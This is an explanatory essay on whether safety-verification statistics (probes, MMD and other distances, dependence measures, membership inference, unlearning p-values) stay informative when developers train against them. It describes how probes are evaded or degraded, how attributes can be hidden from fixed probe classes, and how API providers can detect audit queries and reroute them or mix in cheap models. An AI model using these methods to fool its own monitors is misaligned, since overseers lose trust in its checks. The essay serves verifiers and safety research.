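# Which verification statistics stay informative when a developer optimizes against them

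## What does it mean for a safety statistic to survive optimization?

A verification statistic is a number computed from an AI model's outputs or internal activations and used as evidence about a safety property. The property might be that the model does not lie to its users, or that it has kept no trace of a particular medical record. Nobody can read such a property directly from a network with billions of parameters, so people measure something related and infer the property from it. The developer trains the model, and the verifier measures it and must decide whether to believe the result. A verifier can be a regulator, a customer, an outside auditor, or a safety team in the developer's own company.

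These measurements have begun to matter in law. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act among the rules that increasingly require outside assessment of AI systems. It also notes that a provider who can foresee how an evaluation will run can game the metric. The provider can do this without making a false statement. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve some number, and a developer can train on the verifier's statistic too. A good value may then mean that the model has gained the property the statistic is meant to measure, or only that training produced the value without that property.

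### Four families of statistic

A distance between distributions can measure how much two models' outputs differ. For example, a company that hosts Meta's Llama model for paying customers can save money by quietly running a compressed copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected completions from such services and from Meta's published weights, and measured the distance between the two samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Of the 31 services they tested in summer 2024, 11 gave outputs detectably different from the published model's. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to the tools an AI agent chooses to call.

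Dependence measures quantify how strongly a model's decisions are associated with an attribute that should not matter. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points, and "demographic parity" requires a gap near zero. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes that a malicious platform can manipulate demographic parity relatively easily.

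A company that runs a coding assistant might want an alert whenever the assistant asserts something false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes for roughly this purpose. Probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, and here they should output 1 for a falsehood and 0 otherwise.

A membership inference attack (MIA) predicts whether a given example was in a model's training data. A patient could use one to check whether a hospital's model was trained on her record. The simplest version relies on models' tendency to have lower error on their training examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) calls these attacks the de facto standard for checking whether a model is private.

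In each of the four examples, a low value is the good result. It means the outputs match, the approval rates agree, the probe flags nothing, or the attack does no better than guessing.

### AUROC, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

Probes and membership attacks give every case a score, and AUROC is one way to summarize those scores in a single number. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a lie detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance performance is 0.5. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require a threshold, but for the same reason AUROC alone doesn't determine how many lies the detector would flag in use.

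An average over all pairs can hide a serious failure in a small group. Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, yet B is useless and A exposes one person in a thousand. An average can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. A real attack on an image classifier, which relied on low error alone, was 60% accurate overall but right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it was most confident were training data.

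They therefore recommend the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). The tester sets the threshold so that only, say, 0.1% of non-members (10 out of 10,000) are wrongly flagged, then measures the share of true members above it. The attack with 60% accuracy scores zero on this measure. *LeakBoost* (2026) still uses TPR at low FPR as its primary measure, supplemented by the area under the whole ROC curve. The choice of measure matters more under optimization, because a developer who trains an average down toward chance may leave a few cases fully exposed.

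### The developer's objective

In its simplest form the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta),$$

where L_task measures how badly the model does its job, S is the verifier's statistic (low is good), and λ sets how much the developer cares about S. With λ = 0 the developer ignores the statistic. The task term is there because S alone is too easy to satisfy: as Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, observe, a model whose output does not depend on its input gives away nothing about its training data, and is worthless.

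Recent experiments use nearly this objective. Aether Research (2026), in *Held Out Monitors Sometimes Degrade Even When Not Trained*, rewarded a model for passing a coding test and subtracted λ times a detector's suspicion score. λ was 0.5 or 1 in some runs and rose from 0 to 1 in others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, minimizes a probe's score plus β times a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. Dividing by β gives the form above, with the drift penalty in place of the task loss and λ = 1/β, so the settings of β = 16 and β = 4 correspond to λ = 1/16 and λ = 1/4.

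The Zurich and Tübingen group used the probe as a training signal because they wanted to make models safer. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) defends this kind of work as a normal part of safety research. So a developer who optimizes against a probe need not be hiding anything. But the verifier faces the same difficulty whatever the developer's intention, because the statistic is part of the training objective.

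### Three kinds of pressure

**Choosing among finished runs.** A developer can lower a statistic without training on it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes "soft manipulation", in which a developer trains many plausible models with different settings, keeps those whose error is within a small tolerance of the best, and reports whichever gives the most convenient answer. How far this can move a statistic depends on how much the statistic varies between runs. If that variation is roughly normal, the best of 20 runs beats the average by about 1.9 standard deviations and the best of 100 by about 2.5, so the returns diminish quickly. Still, in the paper's case study, such a search fully reversed a model's estimate of the effect of climate change on extreme wildfires in California.

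It is also the hardest pressure to detect. A verifier who receives the documentation, queries the model, and even reruns the disclosed code on the disclosed data will find no discrepancy, because that code does produce the chosen model. In Chou and colleagues' comparison of audits, only pre-registration exposes the practice, because the developer must commit in advance to a plan for the search and the final model has to come from that plan. Editing the parameters by hand after training ("hard manipulation") is more powerful, but an auditor with the training code and data can discover it.

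**Training against a fixed instrument.** Here the parameters of the probe, test or attack were fixed before the developer began to optimize. A developer who has a copy can use the gradient of its score at every training step to find the direction in parameter space that lowers the score fastest. Picking the luckiest of a hundred runs is a much weaker search than this.

**Training against a refitted instrument.** The developer can also retrain the instrument as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues write this as a contest between a classifier f and an attack h:

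$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_f(h) \Big),$$

where L_D is the classifier's error on its training data D and G_f(h) is the attack's success against f. Their algorithm alternates: several steps that improve the attack against the current classifier, then one step that improves the classifier against the current attack. Their argument for the extra work is that the attacker adapts to whatever model exists, so a defence designed around one particular attack will eventually break. Whether models trained this way lose the unwanted property or hide it better is an experimental matter, and for probes there is by now a fair amount of evidence.

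### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This works as a warning, but it does not distinguish a measure that has become slightly optimistic from one that has become worthless. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which measures fail.

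*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure also selects for its noise. Suppose the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the real goal. The case with the highest M is likely to have both high G and high noise. If G and the noise are independent and normal with mean zero and the same variance, a case with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2. Any imperfect measure has this effect, but it is often mild, because the case with the higher M is still more likely to have the higher G. The size of the effect depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect with normal noise. When the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so selecting harder on M lowers G. A developer who chooses among finished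 runs mainly faces regressional Goodhart.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind speed instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. A probe fitted to a model's activations before the model is trained against it can fail in a similar way when that training moves the activations into a region that the probe's training data didn't cover.

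*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises a class's grades by editing them. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent who has its own goals and knows the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the same four types to discuss language models optimized against a learned reward. Its example of the causal type is answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. The paper set the adversarial type aside on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. That reason doesn't apply to verification, even when the model is weak, because the developer is already a second agent who knows the measure and gains from a good value.

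### Survival, evasion and degradation

A safety statistic survives optimization if it still separates models that have the property from models that lack it after developers have optimized against it. In a hypothetical example, when developers ignore the statistic, 95% of models with the property have a low value and only 5% of models without it do. A verifier who starts at even odds and sees a low value should then be 95% confident that the property holds. Now suppose developers train against the statistic, and 90% of models without the property also reach a low value, while the figure for models with it stays at 95%. The same reading should then leave the verifier only about 51% confident, because both groups produce it almost equally often.

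A low value after training therefore doesn't show by itself that the statistic has failed, because the training may have worked. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter needs an independent measure of the property, such as a separate judgement of whether the model's answers are harmful. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, training against a frozen probe drove the probe's penalty to zero while an automated grader's harmfulness score stayed above 0.40, so the runs would have looked successful without the grader.

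Aether Research distinguishes between evading and degrading a detector that scores individual cases. A detector is *evaded* when bad cases fall below its old threshold, and *degraded* when it can no longer rank bad cases above good ones. In the six-score example above, a threshold of 0.6 flags two of the three lies and no honest answers. If training halves every score, the detector is evaded but not degraded. The lies now score 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2, so the detector flags nothing, but the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.89. A new threshold of 0.3 restores the old performance. A detector can also be degraded without being evaded. If the lies keep their original scores while the honest answers rise to 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3, the detector still flags the same two lies, but it also flags two honest answers, and the AUROC drops to 0.67.

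The frozen probes from Zurich and Tübingen were a clear example of evasion. Activations from harmful and benign answers moved in the same direction until both groups lay on the "benign" side of the probe's boundary. The groups remained as separable as before, and a newly trained probe could tell them apart.

This only partly helps a verifier, because resetting a threshold requires examples from the finished model that are already labelled good or bad. A verifier with only a fixed probe, an old threshold and unlabelled outputs cannot distinguish a model that stopped lying from one whose scores have all shifted down. Aether Research found that detectors not used in training can also fail in both ways, though less predictably.

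### One fixed test, or the best test in a class

The developer's training run is a best response to whatever instrument it faces: it finds the cheapest change that lowers the score. Against a fixed instrument f, the cheapest change is whatever affects f, and everything f ignores can stay as it was. A verifier who instead searches a whole test class F (all linear classifiers, for instance) and reports the maximum,

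$$S_F(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} S_f(\theta),$$

puts the developer in a different position. If the maximum is below some level, then so is the score of every member of F. To get the number down, the developer has to defeat all of them at once.

For example, suppose an attribute Z, such as whether an answer is a lie, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model stores Z in two coordinates of its activations, each equal to Z plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A probe that takes the sign of the first coordinate is right when the noise does not flip that sign, which has probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The best probe on both coordinates takes the sign of their sum. Given Z, the sum has mean 2Z and standard deviation √2, so this probe's accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) = 92.1%.

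Now the developer trains against the probe on the first coordinate, which removes the signal from that coordinate and leaves only noise.

| | Fixed probe, first coordinate | Fixed probe, sum of both | Probe refitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| After training | 50% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The fixed probe is at chance, and a verifier who relied on it would conclude that the model no longer represents Z. A refitted probe moves its weight to the second coordinate and scores 84.1%. The middle column shows a better fixed probe, the sum of the two coordinates. If the developer can erase one coordinate but not both, this is the best linear probe a verifier can commit to in advance, and it guarantees 76.0%. A verifier who chooses the probe after seeing the model gets 84.1%, about eight points more.

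To push the refitted probe down to 50% as well, the developer would have to remove the signal from both coordinates, and the attribute would then really be gone from them. Refitted instruments are useful because they block the easy ways to lower the score without removing the attribute, so actually removing it takes relatively little effort.

Refitting works only for functions inside the probe class, though. Suppose the verifier refits only over probes that look at one coordinate at a time. The developer's model could draw a random sign R for each input, store R in the first coordinate, and store R × Z in the second, with the same noise as before. Each coordinate alone is then independent of Z, so every probe in the class scores exactly 50% however often the verifier refits it. But the two coordinates together still contain information about Z. A probe that multiplies them and takes the sign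 of the product is right whenever the noise flips neither sign or both, which is 73.3% of the time.

High and low values are therefore different kinds of evidence. A high value comes with a particular function f that demonstrates the failure and that anyone can run again. The one precaution is to run it on fresh data, because a wide search will turn up something by luck. Of 1,000 worthless tests, each tried on 100 coin-flip cases, the best will typically be right on about 66. A low value means only that the search actually carried out found no function in F that revealed a problem in the data used. In Nasr and colleagues' algorithm, the attack is one neural network trained for a limited number of steps, so the results are evidence only about attacks that such networks can learn, although the paper presents the contest as a guarantee that no better attack exists. Three years later, Carlini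 and colleagues built an attack that succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones at low false-positive rates, and they warned that algorithms previously thought to be private might not be.

Verification can fail because of the data even when the class of tests is adequate. Chou and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently flexible model, roughly one with at least as many adjustable parameters as scored cases, an edit can move one person's prediction to any value the model can output while leaving every other scored prediction unchanged, apart from those for people whom the model represents identically. On four standard fairness datasets, they could reverse the decision for every individual in the validation data except one, with overall error within 1% of the original model's. If the affected person is missing from the verifier's sample, no function of the remaining predictions will reveal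 the edit.

Widening the test class also has a drawback, because a wider class needs more data. The MMD depends on a kernel, a rule for scoring how similar two outputs are, which determines the differences it can detect. Gao and colleagues point out that if the kernel records only whether each answer passes an automatic check, the distance can be zero between two models that write quite different answers at the same success rate. Other kernels give a distance of zero only when the two distributions are identical. One of these counts exact matches between whole completions. It would detect any difference with enough samples, but long completions almost never repeat, so a sample of realistic size may contain no matches.

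## Do distribution distances stay informative when a model is trained to reduce them?

The maximum mean discrepancy in Gao and colleagues' API test is one of many distances with the same form. Take two distributions P and Q, for instance the answers of a published model and the answers from a company that claims to host it. Take also a test class F of functions that turn an output into a number. The *integral probability metric* is the largest gap in averages that any function in F reveals:

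$$d_F(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F} \big| E_P f - E_Q f \big|,$$

where E_P f is the average of f over outputs drawn from P. A verifier who computes this is using a refitted instrument, because the best f depends on the model. The four distances below differ only in the choice of F.

### Four test classes

*Total variation* (TV) allows every function with values between 0 and 1. The best choice equals 1 for outputs that are more probable under P than under Q, and 0 for all others. TV is therefore the largest gap between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. If one model produces dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers and a second model is within TV 0.02 of it, the second does so in at most 3% of its answers.

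TV also sets a ceiling on every tester. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, draws one output from P on heads or from Q on tails, and asks a tester to name the source. A tester who answers "P" on a set A of outputs is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. With TV = 0.01, that is 50.5%. Ten independent outputs raise the TV at most tenfold, which limits accuracy to 55%, however much computing power is used. A small TV would therefore give a verifier a strong guarantee, but TV is nearly impossible to measure for long texts. Long texts almost never repeat, so the measured TV between even two samples from the same model is usually 1.

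The *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the largest gap between the averages under P and Q of any function whose value changes by at most one unit when the output moves by one unit. However we pair the outputs of P with those of Q, such a function differs across each pair by at most the distance between its two members, so the gap in averages cannot exceed the average distance within pairs. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest gap equals the smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve. Wasserstein-1 is therefore the least average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates it with a P that always outputs 0 and a Q that always outputs t. The Wasserstein distance is |t|, which shrinks smoothly as t approaches 0, while TV stays at 1 until t is exactly 0.

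For the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the kernel is k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, where φ(x) is a list of features of x. The test class is the set of functions f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ where w has length at most 1. The gap in averages is then ⟨w, μ_P − μ_Q⟩, where μ_P and μ_Q are the average feature lists. This gap is largest when w points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, so the MMD is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. Any difference between P and Q that does not change an average feature has no effect on the MMD.

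The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance* applies to single numbers. Its functions are steps, equal to 1 when x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The average of a step is the cumulative distribution function at t, so the KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.

### Two very different distributions at distance zero

Let P be a fair coin that gives +1 or −1, and let Q be the standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0, mean square 1 and mean cube 0.

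| Distance | Test class | Coin versus normal |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, kernel (1 + xy)³ | weighted sums of 1, x, x² and x³ | 0 |
| KS | steps | 0.34 |
| Wasserstein-1 | functions with slope at most 1 | 0.54 |
| Total variation | all functions between 0 and 1 | 1 |

The polynomial kernel's only features are 1, x, x² and x³, up to constants, and their averages are the same under both distributions, so the MMD is exactly zero. The fourth moments differ (1 for the coin and 3 for the normal), so a degree-4 kernel would detect the difference. The largest KS gap is at −1, where the coin's cumulative curve has jumped to 0.5 while the normal curve is at only 0.159. For Wasserstein-1, the optimal transport moves every positive normal value to +1 and every negative one to −1, an average distance of 0.54. TV is 1 because the coin always gives −1 or +1 and the normal distribution gives those values with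 probability zero, so one observation is enough to tell the two apart with certainty.

A developer who trained a model to match the normal distribution by minimizing this MMD could end up with the coin and a perfect score of 0. Raising the kernel's degree only means that more points are needed, because a suitable distribution on k points matches the first 2k − 1 moments of the normal. Five points are enough for an MMD of 0 with a degree-9 kernel, but their KS distance from the normal is still 0.27 and their TV distance is still 1.

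### How few points can satisfy a neural network

The test functions can also be neural networks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to separate them from real ones, and the two train against each other. The generator corresponds to the developer, and the discriminator to an instrument that is refitted as the generator changes. If even the best discriminator cannot separate the generator's images from real ones, one might expect the generator to have matched the real distribution.

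Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that the distance d_F(P, Q) between the real distribution P and a model's distribution Q can be small even when Q outputs only a limited number of items. If Q outputs only m items drawn from P, each equally often, and F consists of discriminators with p adjustable parameters, then an m on the order of p/ε², up to logarithmic factors, makes d_F(P, Q) at most ε with high probability.

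The proof is a counting argument. For one discriminator with values between 0 and 1, the average over m random draws differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With N discriminators, the probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. Once m exceeds ln(2N)/(2ε²), this bound falls below 1, so some list of m items is within ε for all N discriminators at once. For a million discriminators and ε = 0.05, about 2,900 items are enough. A neural network class has infinitely many members, but networks with nearly equal parameters behave nearly alike, so a finite grid can represent them all. The logarithm of the grid's size grows like p times a logarithmic factor, which gives the p in p/ε².

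For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, a tiny fraction of the number of paragraphs a language model could write. Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove this limit, because the bound covers every discriminator in the class. Arora and colleagues point out that more data doesn't remove it either, because it comes from the discriminator's capacity.

The theorem shows that such a distribution exists, but the evidence on whether training finds it is mixed. The paper cites follow-up experiments that confirmed low diversity in trained GANs. It also cites work in which a neural approximation to the Wasserstein distance tracked the visual quality of the images while the generator was training to reduce that approximation. The approximation therefore stayed partly informative under direct optimization against a refitted discriminator, though tracking visual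 quality does not show that it tracked diversity.

A verifier who suspects that a model draws its outputs from a short list can look for repeats. If the model draws uniformly from 100 million stored paragraphs, 12,000 outputs will more likely than not contain an exact duplicate, while a model that composes freely would almost never produce one. The test takes very little computation, and no network of the size above can replace it.

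### Discriminating power costs samples

Larger test classes, the obvious remedy, fail in a different way. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre. They show that the Wasserstein distance between this Gaussian and a random sample from it is at least 1.1 for any sample size polynomial in d. This is large, since two random points are only about 1.4 apart.

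Suppose a verifier compares a model's outputs with a stored reference sample. A model with exactly the right distribution scores above 1, because two independent samples never come close to each other. A model that has memorized the reference sample scores near 0. The memorizing model therefore gets a better score than the correct one, and a developer who has the reference sample can train a model directly toward that score.

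A small class F limits how much a developer can overfit the reference sample. If the sample is large enough that every f in F has the same average on it as on P, within ε, then any model's distance from the sample is within ε of its distance from P. This holds for every model at once, including one trained on the verifier's own reference sample. For neural networks, the required size is again about p/ε². This is one reason the result above is a problem, since a model that only recited a sample this large would also be within ε of P.

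In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) say that F should be large enough that a small distance implies similar distributions, but small enough that the distance measured on m samples approaches the true one quickly, preferably at a rate of 1/√m. They also prove that the weakest form of the first requirement, a distance that is zero only when P = Q, is easy to meet. For outputs in a bounded region, a class of networks with a single ReLU neuron is enough. But the resulting distance can be tiny for distributions that are far apart by standard measures.

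The same distinction applies to *characteristic kernels*, for which the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²) is characteristic, and with σ = 1 it gives an MMD of 0.21 between the coin and the normal, instead of exactly zero. With σ = 10 the kernel is still characteristic, but the MMD falls below 0.0001, and a verifier would need millions of observations to distinguish that from sampling noise. Every kernel gives some features much less weight than others, and a developer who knows the kernel can put the remaining difference in those features.

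Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which compares two completions position by position. They chose it because it is more powerful on small samples than kernels that can separate all distributions, but they acknowledge that it may miss some differences. A kernel that adds up the positions at which two completions agree can detect only changes in how often each token appears at each position. For example, suppose one model answers "safe, proceed" half the time and "unsafe, stop" half the time, while a second answers "safe, stop" and "unsafe, proceed" equally often. Every word has the same frequency at every position, so the distance is zero, although the second model's advice is the reverse of the first's. Accidental damage, such as heavy compression, is unlikely to make the differences cancel this way, but optimization could.

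### Why a p-value above 0.05 is not evidence of equality

Verifiers often want to show that two models are the same, but the usual statistical tests cannot show this. In machine unlearning, for example, a developer removes the influence of chosen data, the forget set, so that, ideally, the model behaves as if it had never seen them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this built from 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The developer must make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the benchmark compares the result with a retain model, trained only on the others.

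For each question in the forget set, a "truth ratio" divides the average probability the model gives to five false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer, with an adjustment for length. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a KS test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's, and Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value as strong forgetting. Later, *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counted a p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning, and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counted 0.05 or more as good forgetting.

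A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two distributions were identical. A small p-value is evidence of a difference. A large one may mean that there is no difference, or only that there were too few data to reveal it. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for forget quality,

$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2),$$

where n is the number of questions in the forget set and D is the observed KS distance. Suppose that D = 0.2 in each of the three versions of the benchmark.

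| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality when D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same discrepancy easily passes with 40 questions and fails by a wide margin with 400. With 40, the two cumulative curves can be 30 percentage points apart and still pass, which is only slightly smaller than the gap between the coin and the normal curve. A developer who wants to pass therefore benefits from using fewer questions.

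P-values can also be high because the truth ratio is a narrow measure. To illustrate their measure, Maini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Phi, a different model from another company, on the same authors, then compared the models' truth ratios on those authors and got a p-value of 0.90. They reasonably present this as a sign that the measure responds to training data, but it also shows that two plainly different models can get a very high score.

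An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The verifier first sets a margin δ, the largest acceptable distance. The test assumes that the true distance is at least δ, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. To check, the verifier computes an upper confidence limit for the distance and passes the model if the limit is below δ. For KS, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple, conservative 95% limit of D + 2.96/√n, where D is the observed distance and both samples have size n. If the two curves coincide on 40 questions, the verifier can conclude only that the true distance is below 0.47. With a margin of 0.1 and an observed distance of 0.05, the model needs about 3,500 questions to pass. Because too little data makes the model fail, the developer has a reason to supply more.

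The margin needs a justification. For unlearning, a natural one is the distance between two retain models that differ only in their random seed, because an unlearned model shouldn't have to come closer to a retain model than another retain model does. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, measured this baseline with a two-way comparison of the likelihoods that each model gives to the other's outputs. For image models that had never trained on Monet's style, the distance between seeds was 0.27. Four unlearning methods applied to a model that knew the style ended between 172 and 335 from the retain model, farther away than the 84 at which they started. All four would fail under any margin near the seed baseline, although a separate style classifier had scored two of them at 99% and 100%.

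Even a well-designed equivalence test shows only that two distributions are close in the distance it uses. A developer can bring truth ratios within the margin while leaving other traces of the data in place. Cho and colleagues found that forget quality changes greatly with the choice of reference answers.

### Which model is an API serving?

Customers who reach a model through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a provider's servers, have much the same problem. The MMD test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions, with an average of only 10 samples per prompt. At that power, a distorted model would still pass more than one time in five. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends a two-sample test of this kind before strongly claiming that two providers serve the same model. For such a claim, the test should include a margin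 for how much the providers may differ, because an ordinary pass shows only that the test found no difference.

Cheaper tests have followed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log-probabilities that two APIs report for it. It then shuffles the results between the two groups many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. *AgentProv* also uses shuffling to calibrate its test of choices among interchangeable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email.

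With enough data, a difference test will also reject honest providers, because different serving software can change a model's outputs even when the weights and settings are the same. Miao and Huang (2026) audited resellers of model access in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* and found that configuration changes alone can cause a rejection. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests against a range of legitimate serving configurations instead of one exact reference. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets a dishonest provider pass with any substitute that behaves like one of those configurations.

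A provider who knows about the test has several options. One is to serve the cheap model on only a fraction q of requests. The customer then receives the mixture (1 − q)P + qQ, and because averages are linear,

$$d_F\big(P,\,(1-q)P + qQ\big) = q\, d_F(P,Q)$$

for every test class F. At q = 10% the distance is a tenth as large, and since sampling noise falls like 1/√n, the verifier needs about 100 times as many samples. But the provider also saves only a tenth as much, so the test still limits the size of the fraud. Suppose a certain feature appears in 20% of the real model's answers and 60% of the cheap model's. If a customer finds it in exactly 20% of 1,000 answers, then with 95% confidence the cheap model served no more than about 5% of them. Miao and Huang estimate this fraction directly, along with the identity of the substitute. In their simulations the error shrinks as the number of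 queries grows. Their method needs a record of how each candidate substitute behaves, so it gives no such estimate for a model that nobody has recorded.

The provider does better by recognizing the audit and sending only those queries to the real model. The distance being measured is then zero, at any sample size and for any test class, and it is uninformative about everyone else's traffic. The audit's value therefore depends heavily on who picks the prompts and whether they look ordinary, which ten copies of the same prompt do not. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) accounts for both rerouting and mixing. It sends each natural prompt once and ranks the response among many responses from a local copy of the claimed model. If the two models match, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* also needs only one response per natural prompt, but it scores that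 response directly by its likelihood under the claimed model.

All of these tests compare frequencies, so none of them can establish that a particular answer came from the right model. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A verifier who has the seed and the weights can recompute the model's output and check that it matches the answer received, apart from small numerical differences. Matching the frequencies is then not enough to pass, but the provider has to cooperate by using the agreed seed.

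## Do dependence measures stay informative when a model is trained to reduce them?

The distances above compare two models. Sometimes a verifier has only one model and wants to know whether its activations X reveal an attribute Z, such as a loan applicant's sex or whether the person asking is an auditor. X and Z are independent if an X and a Z from the same case have the same joint distribution as an X and a Z from two unrelated cases. Most dependence measures amount to a distance between these two distributions, so the choice of test class matters here too.

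### Covariance, mutual information, HSIC and V-information

The *covariance* of X and Z is E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z]. When Z has two values, they split the data into two groups, and the covariance is zero exactly when X has the same average in both. The distribution of X can still differ between the groups in every other respect.

*Mutual information* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions just described,

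$$I(X;Z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X,Z)\,\|\,P(X)P(Z)\big),$$

and it equals the average number of bits by which X reduces uncertainty about Z. For a fair yes-or-no attribute it lies between 0 and 1 bit. It is zero only if X and Z are independent, and then no classifier of any kind can beat guessing. No function of X has more mutual information with Z than X itself has, and an invertible function of X has exactly as much.

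The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) extends covariance with kernels. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, define it as follows. Two kernels turn X and Z into lists of features, and HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values of the covariance matrix between the two lists. If the features are just X and Z themselves, this is a sum of squared covariances. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only under independence. It also equals the squared MMD between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones. The estimate from n examples needs no trained classifier:

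$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

where K and L hold the kernel values for every pair of examples and H subtracts the averages.

*V-information*, or usable information, measures what a particular family V of predictors can extract:

$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X).$$

H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves with access to X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without it. If V contains every predictor, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X) is the mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, a difference of zero means that none of them has a lower average log loss than the best constant guess.

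*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) points out two ways V-information can mislead. Processing X can raise its V-information, because it may put the attribute into a form that predictors in V can use. V-information can also be near zero when accuracy is perfect. A predictor that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% is never wrong, but it extracts only 0.03 bits. This second problem arises only if the predictors in V cannot assign higher probabilities, for example because a penalty keeps the probe's weights small.

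### An attribute hidden in parity

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Z = A xor B, which is 1 when they differ. This is a noiseless version of the earlier example, which used a random sign R and its product with Z. Neither bit alone gives any information about Z, so the covariance of Z with each bit is zero, but the pair gives one full bit of information about Z.

A linear predictor b + w₁A + w₂B has the same average output when Z = 1 as when Z = 0, whatever its weights, so no linear predictor beats a constant under squared error, log loss or any other convex loss. A linear classifier can still beat 50% accuracy, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. For example, the rule "answer 1 if A + B is at least 1" is right in three of the four cases. A verifier who concluded from the first result that no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy would be wrong by 25 percentage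 points.

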